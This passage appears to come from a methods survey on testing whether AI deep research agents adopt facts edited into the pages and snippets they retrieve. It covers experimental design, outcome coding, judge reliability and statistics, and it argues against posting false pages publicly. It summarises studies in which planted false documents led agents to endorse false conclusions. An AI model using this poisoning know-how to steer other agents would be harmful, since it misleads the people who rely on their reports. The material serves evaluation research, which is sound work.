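The Gemini experiment seems to be the only published, controlled test of this kind on a current commercial deep research product. The tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 used the underlying models, and the BBC experiment tested ordinary chatbot answers. The Gemini experiment added whole documents, so it doesn't show how often the product would follow a changed fact on a page it found itself.

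### Why false pages should stay off the public web

Publishing a false page to fill this gap would expose people to it without their consent. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting it as real by that April.

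The team had tried to make the hoax obvious. The preprints thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up. Scientists cited them anyway, and *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that one of the citing papers appeared in the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. The preprint server also removed the originals, but chatbots had already repeated the hoax to people with sore eyes.

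False pages can spoil later experiments too. If a company collects the page as training data, a model may memorize the invented fact, and future testers will not know whether an answer came from the retrieved page or from training.

Zhu and colleagues, Dong and colleagues and the Cornell team all kept their false material off the web for ethical reasons. A tester who needs a real web page could post a harmlessly edited document on an unlisted page, ask search engines not to index it, give the product the address and delete the page afterwards. This would show whether the product follows the content of a page it opens, but not whether it would have found that page by searching.

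## How to run and score an edit test on a cited report

Researchers have changed very different things in the experiments so far, and the change they made limits what a positive result can mean:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What stayed fixed | What they counted | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | The answer, throughout one passage | The question and the reader model | Original and new answers | The reader copied from the passage |
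| Chen, Zhang and Choi | The answer, in some or all of up to 100 passages | The question and the reader model | Original and new answers | The reader followed the edited passages |
| Wu, Wu and Zou | The answer on a web page, by varying amounts | The question and the rest of the page | Adoption at each size of error | The model accepted the page over its memory |
| Abbas and colleagues | A value from the answer, throughout the passages | The question and the rest of the text | False values in the new answer | The claim came from the passages |
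| *MemoReason* | Names, dates and numbers throughout a document | The document's structure and the logic of the questions | Lost accuracy, and wrong answers that fit the original | Familiar facts had helped the model |
| Khan and Bhuyan, after Wallat and colleagues | A phrase, copied into a passage that didn't support the claim | The supporting passage | Citations that moved, minus the control rate | Wording influenced the citation |
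| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | One document, deleted | The search up to that point | Changes in the answer, the next query and the number of turns | The document affected the search |
| *DRNoise* | One false page, added | The question and the true records | Right answers that became the planted one | The agent followed the page over the records |
| Chen and colleagues, on product rankings | Two names, swapped in every snippet | The rest of the snippets | Places moved in the ranking | The ranking responds to the snippets, if it moves further than after a harmless edit |
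| *Is Deep Research Reliable?* | One to five false documents, added | The task, model and tools | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion | A document can determine a conclusion in a long report |

None of these experiments involved changing a fact on a page that a research agent had found itself and then checking the sentence that cited that page. The procedure below combines parts of their methods to do this. It requires control over what the agent reads, so it suits open-source agents better than commercial products.

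### Saving what the agent read

The experimenter first runs the agent normally and saves the report, along with every query, snippet, page and intermediate note. The log should contain the text that the agent received, which may be only part of a page. In the paired runs studied in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, the standard reading tool returned only the first 6,000 characters of each page. An edit beyond that point would never have reached the agent, and the experimenter would have mistaken the result for silent retention.

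Search snippets need editing as well as pages, because an agent can take a fact from a snippet without opening the page. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* gave each false document a snippet that stated or implied the false conclusion.

### Choosing claims and testing the model's memory

A suitable claim gives a specific value, such as a date or an amount, and cites a page that contains it. The experimenter also needs to find every other place the value appears in the saved material.

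Matching text automatically is unlikely to find most sources. In the paired-run study, a search for shared web addresses or identical strings of at least 20 characters linked only 287 of 11,241 pieces of first-draft text (2.6%) to retrieved material across 54 runs. It works better to search for the value in all its likely forms, such as "1.2 million" and "1,200,000", and have a person read the passages.

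Some values won't appear in the saved material. The agent may have calculated them, taken them from its training data or made them up. The experimenter can't test these values by editing a source, but should still report how many there were, because leaving them out would make the agent seem more dependent on its sources than it is.

Requiring a single traceable source also favours obscure facts, which the model is less likely to know. The experimenter should therefore ask the model for each fact without any documents, and report results for known and unknown facts separately. The planned false value should be plausible, and these closed-book answers can confirm that the model doesn't already give it.

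### Changing every copy of the fact

Suppose a city's budget page lists $40 million for roads, $25 million for parks and $15 million for libraries, for a total of $80 million. If the experimenter changes the library figure to $30 million, the total must become $95 million. Libraries' share rises from about 19% to 32%, and they now receive more than parks, so any sentence or chart that shows the old share or ranking must change too.

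The same figure may appear in a press release, a news story, a PDF or a search snippet. If the software divides pages into passages, the figure may also appear in two passages from the same document. For 37% of the Natural Questions items that Khan and Bhuyan used, all five passages came from the same document.

One overlooked copy of the original claim can change the result. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on 84.0% of solvable tasks, but on 35.8% when one page directly stated the right answer. An unedited press release could similarly change the score from adoption to silent retention.

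An experimenter who edits the retrieved pages can easily forget the agent's own notes. If a subagent has already written "$15 million" in its notes, the writer will still see the old figure even if every page has been edited. The experimenter can either edit the notes directly, which tests only the writing, or have the agent take new notes from the edited pages, which tests both reading and writing.

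### Claims that follow from the edited fact

The report may also contain claims that don't appear on any page, such as "libraries receive almost a fifth of the budget". The experimenter should list these before rerunning the agent. *Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026) offers a model. Experts and language models built a graph for each research question, linking facts from particular web addresses to the insights they support, and those insights to broader conclusions. The researchers used the graphs to grade reports, but an experimenter could also follow the links from an edited fact to find every claim that should change.

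The edit has to be large enough to affect these claims. Raising the library budget from $15 million to $16 million would leave its share at almost a fifth, so the sentence could stay the same even if the agent had used the new figure.

Indirect claims need a separate score, because counting them with the direct ones would count a single adoption several times. They can also provide evidence that the direct claim doesn't. If a report gives $30 million but still says "almost a fifth", the agent has adopted the new figure without working out its consequences. If a report omits the amount but now says that libraries receive more than parks, the agent has probably used the edited page.

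### Rerunning the agent with and without the edit

The experimenter can freeze the search, give the agent the edited material, and have it write the report again. Alternatively, the agent can start over and search freely, while the experimenter's software substitutes the edited version whenever the agent retrieves an affected page or snippet. The log of the free search should show whether the agent received the edit.

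Both versions need control runs without edits. A control for the frozen version can't replace one for the free version because search results vary too much. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared AI search answers on 4,044 pairs of consecutive days and found that the cited sources and the brands mentioned changed substantially. The experimenter should alternate edited and control runs over the same period. Results can still differ, as in one pair from the paired-run study where both agents sent the same query about car insurance and received different lists of results.

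That study, run in September 2026, shows how repeat runs can set a baseline. The researchers changed one fact about the user and left the sources alone. In one task, a user who lived in either Hangzhou or Shenzhen asked for a plan to develop leadership skills. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers divided each task into broad subproblems and measured how the agent distributed its searches among them. They compared how much this distribution differed between the two users with how much it differed between repeat runs for the same user.

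For 41 of 57 subproblems, changing the user made more difference than running the agent again. If the user's details had no effect, this would probably still happen for about half the subproblems, so 41 of 57 is only moderate evidence of an effect. Without the repeat runs, the researchers might have attributed all the differences to the user.

The experimenter can edit about ten unrelated facts on different pages in the same run, which takes fewer runs than testing one edit at a time. A single control run then serves all ten edits. Putting many false facts on the same page is riskier, because the agent may start to distrust the page.

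An edit test also needs a rule for when to repeat failed runs. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* reran any task affected by a tool failure, so that a crash wouldn't count as resistance to the false document. The main part of the paired-run study allowed another attempt only if the agent had not yet done anything. This stricter rule is safer because if an edit sends the agent on a long search that ends in a crash, repeating the run until it succeeds would hide one of the edit's effects.

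### Checking that the model can read the edit

After the reruns, the experimenter gives the model the edited page in a new conversation, exactly as the agent received it, and asks what library budget the page gives. If the model answers "$15 million", the edit may be incomplete or unclear, or the model may be answering from memory instead of the text. The experimenter should fix or exclude a faulty edit, but if the edit is sound, the wrong answer is evidence that memory interferes with reading.

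An answer of "$30 million" shows only that the model can read the figure when asked. It may still have overlooked the figure while writing the report. Asking again after the report is finished, with everything the agent gathered, can show whether the model still finds the figure among dozens of other documents.

A model can state a fact without acting on it. In a pilot for the paired-run study, a parent said that reading picture books at home hadn't worked. After a long stretch of unrelated text, a DeepSeek model recalled this in all ten of its answers. But when asked which activity least belonged in a plan for the family, it chose picture-book reading in only two of ten attempts. This was the worst result among five such decision questions, and results on three of them didn't decline as the text grew longer.

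### Coding the outcomes

The experimenter should define the outcomes before seeing the edited reports, as Khan and Bhuyan did by writing down their main outcome before running their scoring program. These five cover most cases:

| Outcome | What the report does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Gives $30 million as its own claim | The figure may come from another source or a miscalculation, which is why the control runs matter |
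| Silently retained | Gives $15 million and mentions no disagreement | The agent may have used an unedited copy, missed the edit, rejected it or relied on memory |
| Conflict reported | Tells the reader that sources disagree about the amount | The disagreement may concern a different year or budget, and the report may still endorse either figure |
| Dropped | Gives no amount | The agent may be avoiding a conflict, or the new draft may simply cover other topics |
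| Other value | Gives, say, $22 million | The agent may have averaged the figures, misread a table or found another page |

Some answers fit none of these categories. "Tens of millions" may fit both figures, so the experimenter should count it separately as unclear. "According to the city, libraries receive $30 million" shows that the page affected the report, but it attributes the figure to the city, so the experimenter should count such sentences separately from strict adoption. An ordinary sentence followed by a citation marker counts as the report's own claim.

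The experimenter should also record which page the report cites for the claim after the edit. If the report gives $30 million but cites a page where the figure is $15 million, the claim depends on the edited page and the citation is wrong.

### How far to trust an automated judge

A language model can do most of the coding, but it is less reliable when the distinctions are difficult. The judge in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* almost always agreed with human annotators, but it was looking for distinctive false conclusions, which is easier than telling whether a report adopts the edited claim or only notes that sources conflict.

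The paired-run study tried several judges and later abandoned them. One, which checked whether reports had gone against the user's requirements, twice flagged a line as a commitment to Haidian, even though the line explicitly listed Haidian as *not* recommended. A judge can make the same mistake twice, so two matching verdicts don't prove that it is right.

Another judge read two whole reports and matched them to two different users. It reported a difference in 23 of 30 pairs for the same user and in 23 of 35 pairs for different users. An experimenter can catch such false positives by mixing unlabeled control reports in with the edited ones. If the judge finds adoptions in the control reports, a person should check whether the new value appears there.

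For the main study, the researchers had a model extract the relevant recommendations from each report twice, swapping the labels for the two users between readings. They accepted a result only if both readings agreed, and counted the rest separately as unknown. Of 110 planned pairs of final reports, 69 were readable. The average score was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.92) on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that both reports matched their own users.

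That interval covers only the readable pairs. The researchers also calculated the average with every unreadable pair scored as −1, and then with every one scored as 1, which gave a range of 0.17 to 0.92. The effect is still positive in the worst case, but it could be much smaller than 0.83. An edit test can use the same method. If 120 of 200 claims were adopted and 10 others were unreadable, the adoption rate would lie between 60% and 65%.

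The human check in this study was weak. The paper reports results for 312 items per round, but it calculated them by scaling up proportions from a 13-item check. The two main reviewers agreed on 8 of the 13. Agreement between the judge's repeated readings shows that it was consistent, but there is little evidence of how often it was correct.

In an edit test, the judge can simply quote the relevant sentence and record which value it gives. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the report. A person should still read every apparent silent retention, because there are usually few of them and a few mistakes can distort the count.

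### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent writes 20 reports, and the experimenter edits the facts behind ten claims in each, for a total of 200. The agent then rewrites the reports with its search frozen, once with the edits and once without them:

| Outcome | With edits | Control run | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value adopted | 120 (60%) | 0 (0%) | +60 |
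| Original value, no conflict mentioned | 40 (20%) | 190 (95%) | −75 |
| Conflict reported | 20 (10%) | 0 (0%) | +10 |
| Dropped | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) | +5 |
| Other value | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |

The new values never appear in the control run, so the full 60% adoption rate can be attributed to the edits. The edits account for only 5 percentage points of the rate of dropped claims, because half as many claims disappear in the control run, where nothing was edited.

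The 40 silent retentions need more work. The experimenter searches the log again and finds that 15 of the original values were also on another page that the agent had read. The agent could have taken these from that page, which leaves 25 claims, or 12.5% of the 200, as candidates for parametric memory. If the claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be:

0.125 ± 1.96 × √(0.125 × 0.875 / 200), or roughly 8% to 17%

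But claims in the same report aren't independent. They share the same notes and writing run, so if the writer doesn't use its notes, it may keep several old values at once. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per report and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same report. With m = 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large. The 200 claims then carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 5% to 20%. Resampling whole reports, as in a cluster bootstrap, avoids guessing ρ.

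Claims in different reports can also be related if they come from the same website. *Don't Measure Once* found that a few websites received most of the citations in AI search. The concentration of citations averaged 0.715 on a scale from 0 (every site receives an equal share) to 1 (one site receives them all).

The closed-book answers can narrow down the 25 candidates. Suppose the model gives the original value without documents for 18 of them. It probably didn't remember the other 7, so the experimenter should look for other copies of those values in the saved material. The model could still have remembered a value while writing the report, even if it couldn't recall it when asked directly.

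Some of the 18 may be justified rejections. If the agent's reasoning shows that in 5 cases it noticed the new value and dismissed it as a mistake, it was using the page even though the report didn't change. The other 13 claims, or 6.5% of the total, are the most likely to have come from memory, though some of these may also be rejections that the agent didn't record in its reasoning.
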